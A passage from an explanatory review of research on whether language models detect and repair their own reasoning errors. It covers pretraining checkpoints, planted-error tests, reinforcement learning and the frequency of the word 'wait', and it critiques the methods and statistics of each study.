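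With an error-free history, larger models did better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect. Scale therefore largely solved the problem of length, but even the largest models became less accurate as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and report that it became stronger with model size. Part of that increase may reflect the larger models' higher starting accuracy, which left more room for a drop.

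Their explanation is that after many wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation of the text, and a larger model may be better at picking up that pattern. If so, the same ability that helps a model learn from examples in a prompt would hurt its performance when the examples are its own mistakes.

Qwen3 models with thinking turned on didn't show the effect. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. For the other models, removing earlier turns from the context reduced the effect, while telling them to check their answers didn't fully eliminate it.

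This result doesn't show self-repair. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model made the right change to the total, even if the previous total was wrong, and their measure of success on the whole task gives no credit for correcting an earlier error. They also noticed that the thinking models' reasoning didn't refer back to previous answers, so these models may have avoided repeating their mistakes by working through each turn afresh, without recognising that the earlier answers were wrong.

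## Recovery from planted errors during pretraining

Comparing checkpoints, which are snapshots of a single model saved during training, avoids most of the problems of comparing products such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Two checkpoints from the same run have the same architecture and size, but the later one has trained on more text. The research institute Ai2 released the data, code and training recipes for its OLMo-2 models, so outsiders can look up what the models learned from.

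*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* tested 40 of these checkpoints: 19 with 7 billion parameters, 10 with 13 billion and 11 with 32 billion. The earliest had trained on 38 billion tokens and the latest on about 6 trillion. By the usual estimate, their training computation ranges from about 1.6 × 10²¹ to 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, a factor of more than 700. All 40 come from the first stage of pretraining and had no later training.

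The comparison has fewer confounds than one between products, but a trend across all 40 checkpoints still reflects both longer training and larger model size. More than half of the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints had been trained on fewer than 400 billion tokens, while the larger models' first checkpoints had already been trained on at least 546 billion.

### How the researchers obtained the errors

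Essential AI's researchers used two kinds of wrong solution. For the first kind, they planted errors. On the GSM8K word problems, they had DeepSeek-V3 turn a correct solution into a short program, change something in it and turn it back into words. They made seven kinds of change:

- At the beginning, they altered a starting quantity.
- In the middle, they changed a calculation, added an unnecessary one or left out a necessary one.
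- At the end, they did one of the same three things to the last step.

Seven changes to each of 1,319 questions gave 9,233 solutions. The researchers discarded 163 whose final answer had stayed the same, which left 9,070.

The researchers did something similar with five other datasets. GSM8K-Platinum is a cleaned-up version of GSM8K. BIG-Bench Hard contains 27 kinds of reasoning puzzle. CruxEval has two tasks about short Python functions: predicting the output from an input, and finding an input that gives a stated output. For the CruxEval tasks, the researchers ran the code to confirm that each planted answer was wrong, and they removed solutions that mentioned the right answer or admitted a mistake. TriviaQA has no reasoning to corrupt, so the model received a misleading passage and a wrong answer instead.

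The second kind of wrong solution came from the models. The researchers ran every checkpoint on the original questions and kept its wrong answers, but only for questions that all checkpoints of that size had failed. For GSM8K, this left 140 questions for the 7-billion-parameter model, 129 for the 13-billion and 68 for the 32-billion.

In both cases, the model continued from the faulty solution with the word "Wait," added at the end. One GSM8K question concerns a $400 radiator bought at 80% off and a mechanic who works three hours at $50 an hour. The faulty solution correctly worked out $80 for the radiator and $150 for the mechanic, then gave $80 as the total. A 7-billion-parameter checkpoint trained on 353 billion tokens wrote that 80 was not the answer, that it had forgotten the mechanic, and that the total was $230.

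The same checkpoint also produced explicit reflection on a question about how many trucks a company needs to deliver some flagstones, but this time it didn't repair the error. The faulty solution gave 0.0375 trucks. The model wrote that this wasn't a whole number, then rounded it down to 0.037 trucks.

To count explicit reflection, the researchers gave DeepSeek-V3 a description and a few examples and had it classify each continuation. They compared its labels with those of human annotators on 120 questions from each of three datasets. On GSM8K, 95% of the texts it labelled as reflection were reflection according to the annotators (precision), and it found 71% of the reflections they had found (recall). Precision and recall were 98% and 76% on CruxEval's output task, and 100% and 61% on TriviaQA.

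The classifier therefore undercounts explicit reflection. It also overcounts implicit reflection, because the study counts every correct answer without a detected reflection as implicit. If the classifier misses more reflections from early checkpoints than from late ones, it could create part of a trend or hide one.

### More reflection, but less improvement on the models' own errors

Of the 240 pairs formed by six datasets and 40 checkpoints, the checkpoint recovered from at least one planted error in 231 and from at least one of its own errors in 154. The table gives the number of successful checkpoints for each dataset, followed by correlations with the logarithm of training compute. A correlation of 1 would mean that the measure rises by the same amount each time compute doubles.

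| Dataset | Checkpoints that corrected any error (planted / own) | Correlation for accuracy (planted / own) | Correlation for explicit reflection (planted / own) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40 / 35 | 0.73 / 0.44 | 0.77 / 0.88 |
| CruxEval, find the input | 31 / 21 | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.67 / 0.70 |
| CruxEval, predict the output | 40 / 22 | 0.72 / 0.38 | 0.78 / 0.49 |
| GSM8K | 40 / 28 | 0.84 / 0.26 | 0.84 / 0.75 |
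| GSM8K-Platinum | 40 / 26 | 0.84 / 0.32 | 0.85 / 0.75 |
| TriviaQA | 40 / 22 | 0.72 / 0.09 | 0.49 / 0.73 |

On GSM8K, the correlation between accuracy and computation is 0.84 for planted errors and 0.26 for the models' own errors. Even if the 40 checkpoints were independent, a correlation of 0.26 would not be statistically significant by the usual standard. Many of them come from the same training run, so they aren't independent, and the evidence is weaker still.

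In the last column, explicit reflection about the models' own errors on GSM8K rose almost as reliably as reflection about planted ones. With more pretraining, the models wrote more often that their answers were wrong, but there is little sign that they got better at correcting them. On CruxEval's input task, models also began to point out their errors before they began to correct them.

An explicit reflection can also misdescribe the error. In one BIG-Bench Hard problem, the planted solution counted ten vegetables instead of twelve. A 32-billion-parameter checkpoint recognized that there was an error, but it said it had forgotten the onion, which the solution had already counted, and changed the total to eleven.

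### How the added word changes accuracy

The added "Wait," is a hint, so the researchers also tried GSM8K-Platinum with no added text (condition A) and with the words "Wait, I made a mistake" (condition B). Accuracy on planted errors rose with pretraining even in condition A. It was highest in condition B, and the results with "Wait," fell between the two. They fit this formula:

accuracy with "Wait," = e × (accuracy in B) + (1 − e) × (implicit accuracy in A)

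Here *e* is the rate of explicit reflection after "Wait,", and implicit accuracy in A is the share of questions the model answers correctly in condition A without explicitly mentioning a mistake.

Suppose a checkpoint reflects explicitly on 40% of the faulty solutions. Its accuracy is 60% when a statement that there is a mistake is added to the text and 20% when nothing is added. The formula predicts 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20% = 36%. If a later checkpoint reflects on 70% of the solutions and nothing else changes, the prediction rises to 48%.

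The formula closely resembles the first half of the self-repair formula, where the gain depends on the hit rate and the repair rate. The rate *e* acts as a hit rate because every solution is wrong. Accuracy in B is close to a repair rate because the added sentence gives the model outside feedback, so it doesn't have to notice the error itself. By this account, "Wait," helps to the extent that it gets the model to acknowledge an error, and after that the model does about as well as if someone had told it about the error.

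The researchers conclude that explicit reflection and accuracy are causally connected. They changed the added words, so the words certainly caused the difference in accuracy. But they didn't control which solutions the model reflected on, so it may have reflected mainly on errors it could already correct. A formula that fits the averages can't rule this out.

The study also can't measure false alarms, because it adds "Wait," only after errors. The rise in reflection might just mean that the models learned during pretraining that an objection usually follows this word.

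Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, come closest to running the missing test on another open model. They gave the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 base model a series of correct steps, either unchanged or with one arithmetic error added, and recorded whether it wrote "wait" unprompted within two sentences. It wrote "wait" after 47.1% of the passages with an error and 19.9% of those without.

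This base model could evidently tell the two apart to some degree. But if one passage in ten contained an error, only about a fifth of its "waits" would follow an error. Unlike the OLMo-2 checkpoints, it had been through mid-training, a later stage whose data included reasoning traces, so its result doesn't show what a model can learn from ordinary pretraining text alone.

Kou and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about automatic classifiers. They had experts label 60 sentences from the OLMo-3 base model and from the same model after reinforcement learning. By the experts' labels, the weighted rate of revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. When one language model was used as the judge, the rate instead fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, while another model's labels gave rates close to the experts'. Essential AI's classifier agreed well with human labels, but the published comparison covers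 only three of the six datasets, without separate results for early and late checkpoints.

### Whether one success is enough

The count of 231 pairs is weaker evidence than it seems because a pair counts even if the model corrects only one item. On GSM8K, correcting one of the 9,070 planted errors is an accuracy of about 0.01%.

This threshold is also easier to meet on the planted errors, because there are so many more of them. A model with a 0.1% chance of answering any item correctly would almost certainly succeed at least once in 9,070 tries, but would have only a 13% chance of doing so in 140 tries and a 7% chance in 68. The difference between 231 and 154 could therefore be this large even if the models handled both kinds of error equally well.

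The 240 pairs also aren't independent. GSM8K and GSM8K-Platinum share most of their questions, so 80 of the pairs test nearly the same thing twice.

Counting every right answer as reflection makes the test even easier to pass. A model can guess correctly on multiple-choice puzzles, and on TriviaQA a response counts as right if the correct answer appears anywhere in it. One 13-billion-parameter checkpoint, asked for pi to three decimal places, said the question was ambiguous and offered both 3.142 and 3.141, which the scoring program marked as correct.

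In another example, the correct answer to a question about mixing drinks is 15 litres of water. A 13-billion-parameter checkpoint had calculated 14.67 because it subtracted a spilled litre of orange drink as if it were pure water. After "Wait,", it wrote that 14.67 wasn't a whole number and that a physical quantity can't be 14.67 litres, so it rounded up to 15. The study counts this as a successful explicit reflection, although the model never found its mistake.

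This generous definition affects the GSM8K trends less. With planted errors, correct answers with explicit reflection had a correlation of 0.86 with compute, compared with 0.01 for correct answers without it. This suggests that the models did not merely get better at ignoring the faulty text and solving the problem afresh, because that improvement would be expected to produce more correct answers without reflection. On TriviaQA, the correlation for correct answers without reflection was 0.62, probably because later checkpoints had learned more facts.

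### Why the own-error tests are so much harder

The own-error sets contain only questions that every checkpoint of the same size got wrong. This lets the researchers compare checkpoints on identical questions, but it removes the errors that a model was most likely to learn to correct. If a late 7-billion-parameter checkpoint solved a question on its first try, that question was excluded for all 7-billion-parameter checkpoints, including early ones that had failed it.

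Models may be unable to repair their answers to some of the questions that every checkpoint failed, because the questions or their answer keys are flawed. GSM8K-Platinum, a cleaned-up version of GSM8K, has 8% fewer questions, but its own-error sets are 18 to 26% smaller. This suggests that flawed questions were unusually common among those that every checkpoint failed.

The questions also change with model size. The 32-billion-parameter model is tested only on the 68 GSM8K questions that none of its checkpoints answered correctly, which are probably harder on average than the 140 used for the 7-billion-parameter model. The published correlations appear to combine the three sizes, so the test gets harder as computation increases. This would lower the correlation even if each model were improving at self-repair.

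Planted errors are easier to recover from than the model's own errors. Many occur in questions that the model could answer correctly on its own. Three of the seven kinds affect only the last step, as in the radiator example, where the model only had to add two numbers already in the text. When the planted error is an extra calculation at the end, the right answer may appear just before it.

The two kinds of faulty solution in the Essential AI study differ in their errors and in the questions they come from. A base model sees both kinds in the same place, as text to continue, so authorship can't explain the gap here, unlike in Tsui's experiments.

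Separate evidence suggests that skill at correcting planted errors may not carry over to a model's own errors. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to teach self-repair by training models on solutions with planted errors and their corrections. The models learned to correct planted errors reliably, but not the errors they made themselves, even on toy tasks and even though the planted errors covered the overall range of real ones. The experiment tested deliberate training, so it doesn't show what happens in pretraining.

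The Essential AI results support the claim that pretraining on ordinary text can give a model some ability to recover from planted errors when prompted by a hint, and that this ability grows with more training. The weak results on the models' own errors are inconclusive, because the test would probably have produced weak results even if self-repair had improved. A better test would collect each checkpoint's errors on questions it sometimes answers correctly, then compare revising those answers with attempting the questions again from scratch.

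### A gradual rise

The researchers describe the ability as appearing early and improving steadily. On five of the six datasets, even the earliest checkpoint corrected at least one planted error. Any threshold for doing so must be below 38 billion tokens, the amount on which the earliest 7-billion-parameter checkpoint had trained.

The exception is the CruxEval task of finding an input, where nine checkpoints corrected none of the 605 planted errors. This looks more like a threshold, but the scoring method might explain it. The scoring program looks for the answer between special tags, which a model early in pretraining may fail to produce. The task also requires an exact answer, so partial improvement doesn't raise the score.

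The correlations don't establish the shape of the curve, because a sudden jump between two levels can also give a high correlation. Perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model, gives better evidence because it doesn't depend on the model answering correctly. The researchers took faulty solutions from GSM8K-Platinum and compared the perplexity when each ended in the wrong answer its reasoning led to and when it ended in the right one.

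The models assigned a higher probability to the wrong ending than to the right one, as one would expect from systems that predict how a text continues. The difference shrank during pretraining and was close to zero for some 32-billion-parameter checkpoints, but it never reversed. A model can therefore move towards the right answer for a long time before its output changes, which is one way a gradual improvement could look sudden in a pass-or-fail test.

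The researchers also compared six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and accuracy on planted errors rose with size on these tasks too. They nevertheless suggest that there must be some critical level of self-reflection after pretraining, beyond which a model is likely to become good at long reasoning with further training. This hypothesis isn't tested by their experiments, which end before that further training.

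### How often base models reflect without a hint

A model that can recover from an error after "Wait," won't benefit much in ordinary use if it rarely writes such words itself. According to Kou and colleagues, the finished 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 base model wrote "wait" 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens. OLMo-3 wrote it 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the first stage of pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training.

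In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for spontaneous reflection in the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B by searching its answers to 500 competition problems for words such as "wait", "recheck" and "reconsider". About 0.6% of the answers contained such words, compared with almost 100% for a version of the model trained on reasoning traces.

Their example of spontaneous reflection is an answer to a problem about a number sequence. The eighth step is headed "Reconsider the relationship between geometric and arithmetic subsequences", but the model then answers 2, when the correct answer is 504. A keyword search that finds a word associated with reflection doesn't show that the model had found a mistake.

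Zhu and colleagues suspected that the base model was more able to reflect than its 0.6% rate of reflection suggested. They took reasoning by the further-trained model, cut it off just before a word like "wait", and let the base model continue. The base model's rate of reflection rose to 18.6%.

They interpret this as a latent capacity for self-reflection, which is plausible. But the inserted text also has the chatty style of a reasoning trace, in which "wait" is a natural next word whether or not anything is wrong. In one of their examples, the further-trained model writes "Wait a minute" before checking a result that is already correct. To show that the base model was responding to a problem in the reasoning, they would need to cut the same text at other points and see how often the model reflected there.

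Zhu and colleagues also compared the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally for each token. They took one group from tokens immediately before a reflection and another from identical tokens, often full stops, with no reflection in the next 100 tokens. In a two-dimensional projection, the groups overlapped in the early layers of both the base model and the further-trained one, began to separate in the middle layers and were clearly apart near the end.

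Comparing identical tokens is a sensible precaution, but the result is less surprising than the paper suggests. The model predicts the next token from the hidden state at the current one, so its state in the last layers has to differ depending on whether it is about to write "wait" or something else. The separation in the middle layers is more informative, though it doesn't show that the model has judged its reasoning to be wrong.

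Zhu and colleagues also changed the model's hidden states directly. They calculated the average difference between the two groups and used it to steer Qwen2.5-1.5B towards reflection. This raised its accuracy on the competition problems from 27.5% to 36.9%, while appending "wait" to short answers raised it only to 29.6%. Steering also made the answers longer, and Zhu and colleagues don't report how many correct answers became wrong, so the gain may come as much from extra reasoning as from repair.

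*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a model's hidden states can contain information missing from its answers. The experiments used Pythia, another open model family with saved checkpoints. A probe (a simple program that reads the hidden states) predicted which answer those states pointed to. When the probe's answer differed from the model's output, the experimenters pushed the hidden states towards the probe's answer. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, this corrected 1.9% of failures early in pretraining and 66.8% at the end.

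The study also measured accuracy over all test items, to account for correct answers that the procedure broke. The procedure lowered this accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8% early in pretraining but raised it from 32.3% to 75.3% at the end. The unmodified model improved by only about 7 points between those checkpoints. Pretraining had put much more of the needed information into the hidden states than the model used in its answers. However, the probe detected the errors, so the model didn't repair itself.

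### Altered steps in finished models

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested recovery without a hint in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. Seven models each wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. A separate model then altered a step, for example by changing 1.5 to 15 or multiplication to division, and the original model continued from there. The table gives the share of GSM8K problems each model solved with and without the alteration, and the second as a percentage of the first.

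| Model | Parameters | Without alteration | With alteration | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 7 billion | 88.0% | 10.8% | 12% |
| Nemo | 12 billion | 87.7% | 9.3% | 11% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 90.8% | 12.1% | 13% |
| QwQ Preview | 32 billion | 95.2% | 66.4% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 96.4% | 43.1% | 45% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 95.1% | 41.8% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 96.4% | 89.3% | 93% |

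Only QwQ and R1 were marketed as reasoning models. The others had ordinary instruction training, so their results don't isolate the effect of pretraining, but they do show that models can recover without special training in long reasoning. In one case, Llama 3.3 used an overtime rate of 1.5 times normal pay because of the alteration, then wrote that the problem specified 1.2 and corrected the calculation.

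The comparison with unaltered accuracy is an advantage over the pretraining study because it shows that lack of mathematical ability can't explain why the three smallest models solved so few problems after an alteration. All seven models could solve at least 87% of the problems normally. The three smallest models' scores fell by 78 points on average. According to the table, the three models from 32 to 72 billion parameters lost 45 points on average, though the paper's text gives 41.7 for larger models.

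These results don't establish a threshold somewhere between 27 and 70 billion parameters, because each model comes from a different family and QwQ did better than models twice its size. Silver and colleagues say they would need to compare sizes within one family to find out whether explicit self-correction emerges with scale. The gap between small and large models was also narrower on harder competition problems, where the three smallest models kept between 31% and 44% of their normal accuracy.

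QwQ's score on GSM8K fell from 66.4% to 24.0% when it continued an altered solution begun by another model instead of one it had begun itself. This was lower than the scores of Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. Silver and colleagues found that QwQ often didn't return to its usual self-questioning style after an unfamiliar opening. R1 scored 87.0% under the same conditions, so a reasoning model doesn't have to depend on its own style to recover.

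## What reinforcement learning and reasoning traces add

Zero-RL applies reinforcement learning directly to a base model and rewards only solutions that end in the right answer. The developer never shows the model an example of checking or correcting a step, but if solutions that include a check are right more often than others, training should still make checks more common.

Many of these experiments use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each solution with the others that the model wrote for the same problem:

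advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of eight solutions are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. Each right solution then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the right solutions and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. Among right solutions, a "wait" that led to a correction gets no more credit than one that changed nothing.

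We can work out roughly what this does to reflection by treating it as a single yes-or-no choice. If a share *f* of the solutions contain reflection, then

push towards reflection = f × (1 − f) × (accuracy with reflection − accuracy without it)

Training discourages reflection when reflective solutions are less accurate than others, so it can remove reflection as well as strengthen it. This effect is close to zero when the model hardly ever reflects. For the same difference in accuracy, the effect is about 475 times as strong when 5% of solutions contain reflection as when 0.01% do. The effect of zero-RL should therefore depend heavily on what the base model already does.

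### R1-Zero and its base model

In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that reflection had emerged in R1-Zero, which it trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base (zero-RL). As training continued, the solutions grew longer and words such as "wait" became several times more frequent. In one solution the model stopped partway to re-evaluate its steps, which became known as R1-Zero's "aha moment". The number of parameters stayed the same, so if the ability was new, it came from training rather than size.

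Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 MATH problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base and five much smaller base models. Nearly all of them, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, already produced some reflection before any reinforcement learning. In a problem about Pascal's triangle, DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

Such passages are hard to count reliably. Liu and colleagues combined a keyword search with labels from GPT-4o-mini because each method made mistakes. The keyword search flagged one solution that only increased a number and then added an instruction to "check again". They also counted a question as showing reflection if any of eight answers contained it. By that standard, a model that reflects in only 2% of its answers would show reflection on about 15% of questions. The result therefore establishes that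 the base model could reflect, but not that it did so often.

R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model and answered many more questions correctly. To see whether the two were connected, Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, drew 100 answers to each, and compared the answers that contained reflection with those that didn't. The reflective answers were no more accurate on nearly half of the questions and more accurate on the rest. A "wait" is therefore poor evidence that an answer is right, though the result doesn't show that reflection is useless.

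Longer solutions are also poor evidence of reflection. The average correct answer grew from 621 characters in the base model to 4,965 in R1-Zero, but the average incorrect one grew from 1,039 to 8,206. Liu and colleagues suggest that part of the growth may come from a flaw in GRPO, which divides each solution's effect on training by its length. If a 100-token wrong solution and a 1,000-token one have the same advantage, each token of the longer solution receives a tenth of the penalty. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, even if the extra text contains no useful checks.

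### Where the word "wait" comes from

DeepSeek hasn't released enough of its training history for outsiders to find out where any reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base came from. Kou and colleagues studied other models, measuring how often the word "wait" appeared in the output of 120 finished ones, mostly on MATH-500, 500 problems drawn from MATH. They counted a model as using the word if it appeared at least once per 20,000 tokens.

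| Training | Models that use "wait" | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL from a base without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Reasoning traces, from a base without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Further training of a base that uses the word | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that uses the word | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |
| Base model not released | 4 of 4 | 4.24 |

The 18 zero-RL runs started from nine base models in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but the word stayed nearly absent in 17 of the runs. In contrast, all but one of the models trained on reasoning traces started using the word. The exception tended to open its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead, presumably because its traces did.

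The contrast is clearest between two models trained from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained with zero-RL, solved 91.4% of MATH-500 and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. DeepSeek's version, trained on traces from R1, solved 89.5% and wrote it 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens. The first model's score suggests that "wait" does not mark an ability that a 32-billion-parameter model needs to solve these problems.

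Part of the accuracy gain probably comes from the models learning to handle the prompt format. Before training, Qwen2.5-32B scored 10.8% with Open-Reasoner-Zero's prompt template (the fixed text around each question) but 35.8% with the one for DeepSeek's version. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 16.9% to 76.0% in one of Kou and colleagues' runs, but Liu and colleagues got 69.0% from the same base model without a template. So the median gain of 42.9 points overstates how much these models' reasoning improved. The finding about the word doesn't depend on the size of the gain.

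OLMo-3 provides the best evidence of when the word appears, because its developers released checkpoints from each training stage. The word became about 100 times more frequent during mid-training, when the data first included reasoning traces. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 0.1% to 35.7% over the same stage. The timing suggests that the word came from the traces, but it can't establish which examples were responsible or whether the word contributed to the higher accuracy.

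Newer base models often already use the word "wait". All four sizes of Qwen3.5 that Kou and colleagues tested used it before post-training, and the smaller ones used it more. The model with 0.8 billion parameters used it 1.96 times per 1,000 tokens, compared with 0.93 for the one with 9 billion. Measuring reflective ability by the frequency of "wait" would therefore suggest that the ability shrinks with scale, even though the larger model solved 88% of the problems and the smaller one 44%.

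The exception among the 18 zero-RL runs is General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, while the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000, usually to introduce a correction such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." Kou and colleagues suggest that the habit was latent in the base model, whose pretraining included a stage rich in reasoning and synthetic text. This can't be the whole explanation, since their own zero-RL recipe produced "wait" only 0.03 times per 1,000 tokens from the same base model. With the larger Qwen3-14B-Base, the General-Reasoner recipe produced it only 0.04 times per 1,000, just below the threshold.

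### What zero-RL does to a habit the model already has

When the base model already used "wait", the effect of zero-RL on how often it used the word depended on the training recipe. The OLMo-3 developers' recipe raised the rate from about 5 to 12.7 per 1,000 tokens, and accuracy rose from 52.3% to 84.9%. In Xiaomi's MiMo, the rate rose from 4.95 to 6.62. But when Kou and colleagues trained the OLMo-3 base for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, the rate fell to 0.81 times its starting value. By the same step, the developers' recipe had raised it to 1.58 times its starting value.

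They also taught the habit to a model that lacked it, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, by fine-tuning it on 512 correct solutions containing sentences that began with "Wait,". The model then used the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of zero-RL, the model didn't use the word once in 3 million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. The word disappeared just as completely when the researchers raised the token limit, which suggests that length wasn't the cause, even though almost half of the fine-tuned model's solutions had hit the original limit and received no reward.

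The formula above implies that reflection should disappear if solutions that contain it are less accurate. Lower accuracy is plausible for a small model that had copied the word from 512 examples without learning to do anything useful with it. Kou and colleagues did not test this explanation or determine how much of the difference from OLMo-3 comes from the source of the habit and how much from the recipe.

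More frequent use of "wait" could mean that a model notices more errors or that it says the word more readily. To tell these apart, Kou and colleagues repeated their planted-error test of the OLMo-3 base model on later checkpoints and calculated two measures from the theory of signal detection:

sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

bias: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

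The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A model that writes "wait" equally often with and without an error has a *d′* of 0. Its *c* is high if it rarely writes "wait", with or without an error, and low if it often does.

| OLMo-3, 7 billion parameters | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
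| After zero-RL | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

The model used the word more freely, but it also became better at using it in the right places. Kou and colleagues had wrongly predicted that the word would lose its connection with errors as it became more common. The result is good evidence that zero-RL can make a model of fixed size better at noticing errors, at least for simple errors like these.

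The practical improvement is modest. If one passage in ten contained an error, the share of "waits" that follow an error would rise only from about 21% to about 24%. The test also ends once the model writes "wait" or two sentences have passed, so it doesn't measure whether the model then fixed anything.

Reinforcement learning made less difference to OLMo-3 models that had already learned from reasoning traces. With "wait" and similar phrases counted together, *d′* rose from 0.82 to 1.02 in the 7-billion-parameter model but fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in the 32-billion-parameter one. After this training, the larger model was no better than the smaller at reserving these phrases for errors. Each size had only one training run, so the difference between them may not mean much.

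### Checking without saying so

A model can check its work without writing "wait". Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 base models favour phrases like "double-check" and "re-examine", while Llama models favour "think again". Their finding that Qwen2.5 reflects before reinforcement learning is therefore compatible with Kou and colleagues' finding that it almost never writes "wait". Kou and colleagues also looked for other openers, such as "hmm" and "let me check", and found that none of them replaced "wait" in zero-RL runs, but no list of words can cover every way of checking a step.

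In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained models to play Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Early in training, Qwen-2.5-3B would write that a result was too high before trying another combination. Later it stopped announcing its checks and just tried one combination after another until one worked, so we would conclude from its words alone that it had stopped checking.

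Gandhi and colleagues mainly wanted to explain why two models of the same size respond so differently to the same training. Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B started out about equally bad at Countdown. After 250 steps of identical reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to look for four habits in the models' solutions: verifying results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama.

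Llama-3.1-70B, a base model with 70 billion parameters, generally showed more of these habits than the small Llama, though it still rarely backtracked. The small Qwen model showed more of all four habits than Llama-3.1-70B did. Size therefore seems to have helped within the Llama models, but the difference between families was bigger than the effect of roughly 23 times as many parameters.

This comparison alone wouldn't prove that the habits caused Qwen's success, because the two models differ in much else. So Gandhi and colleagues gave Llama the habits before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning it on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written. When these solutions included backtracking, Llama went on to improve about as much as Qwen. Two controls make this convincing:

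- Solutions with no reasoning, or with meaningless filler of the same length, left Llama at about 30 to 35%. Permission to write longer answers was not enough.
- Solutions that showed all four habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. Llama can't have benefited simply by learning the answers.

Both results fit the formula because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in some of the rewarded solutions, and the priming made sure backtracking appeared. Training then kept the behaviour that was useful. After priming with all four habits, Llama backtracked and verified more as training went on, but set fewer subgoals and worked backwards less.

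These habits are unusually useful in Countdown because a player can check a result with simple arithmetic and loses only a little time on a wrong combination. A planted habit may not help on mathematics problems, as the disappearance of "wait" from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B suggests. The priming data also came from Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web pages that they had selected and processed to emphasise the four habits. Llama again matched Qwen on Countdown, so the examples need not come from the task itself.

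Liu and colleagues found a similar effect of pretraining on the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, though they measured accuracy and not reflection. Zero-RL raised the model's score on MATH-500 from 6.4% to 10.0%. It raised the score from 18.4% to 38.0% after extra pretraining on mathematical text, and from 0.6% to 50.0% after extra pretraining on mathematical questions and answers. The 0.6% starting score is so low that format may explain part of that last gain. These results suggest that a model that looks too small to benefit from reinforcement learning may only have had the wrong pretraining.

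### Zero-RL at a trillion parameters

All of Kou and colleagues' zero-RL runs used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so the results don't rule out that much larger models may develop new habits that smaller ones have to inherit. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) claim something close to this in *Ring-Zero*. They applied zero-RL to two base models from the Chinese company Ant Group, one with 104 billion parameters and one with a trillion. For each token, the smaller model uses about 7 billion of its parameters and the larger uses about 63 billion.

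The smaller model needed a specially designed reward to learn to verify its answers and lay out its solutions clearly. The trillion-parameter model reportedly did both without one. It also scored higher on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems for school students, reaching 89% after 3,600 training steps, compared with 72% after 5,200 for the smaller model.

Qwen-2.5-3B came to verify its Countdown results more often during ordinary reinforcement learning, though it has about 3% as many parameters as the 104-billion-parameter model that needed special help. So any threshold between 104 billion and a trillion parameters at which verification emerges is specific to these two models and this training. With only two sizes to compare, differences in pretraining could also explain the difference between them. Tang and colleagues believe that some of the trillion-parameter model's habits, such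 as swearing when it finds an error, come from internet forums in the pretraining data. Its habit of checking may have a similar origin.

In their example of a well-structured solution, the model verifies its work but repairs nothing, because its formula is already right. The model derives a formula that describes two random variables and confirms that it equals 1 at the origin, as any such formula must. It then compares the behaviour of each variable with known distributions. These are sensible checks, and the first would catch many algebraic slips. In another example, which also counts as reflection by the usual definition, the model becomes confused about what a question is asking, decides that the question probably left something out, and writes that it will "wing it and go with 2".

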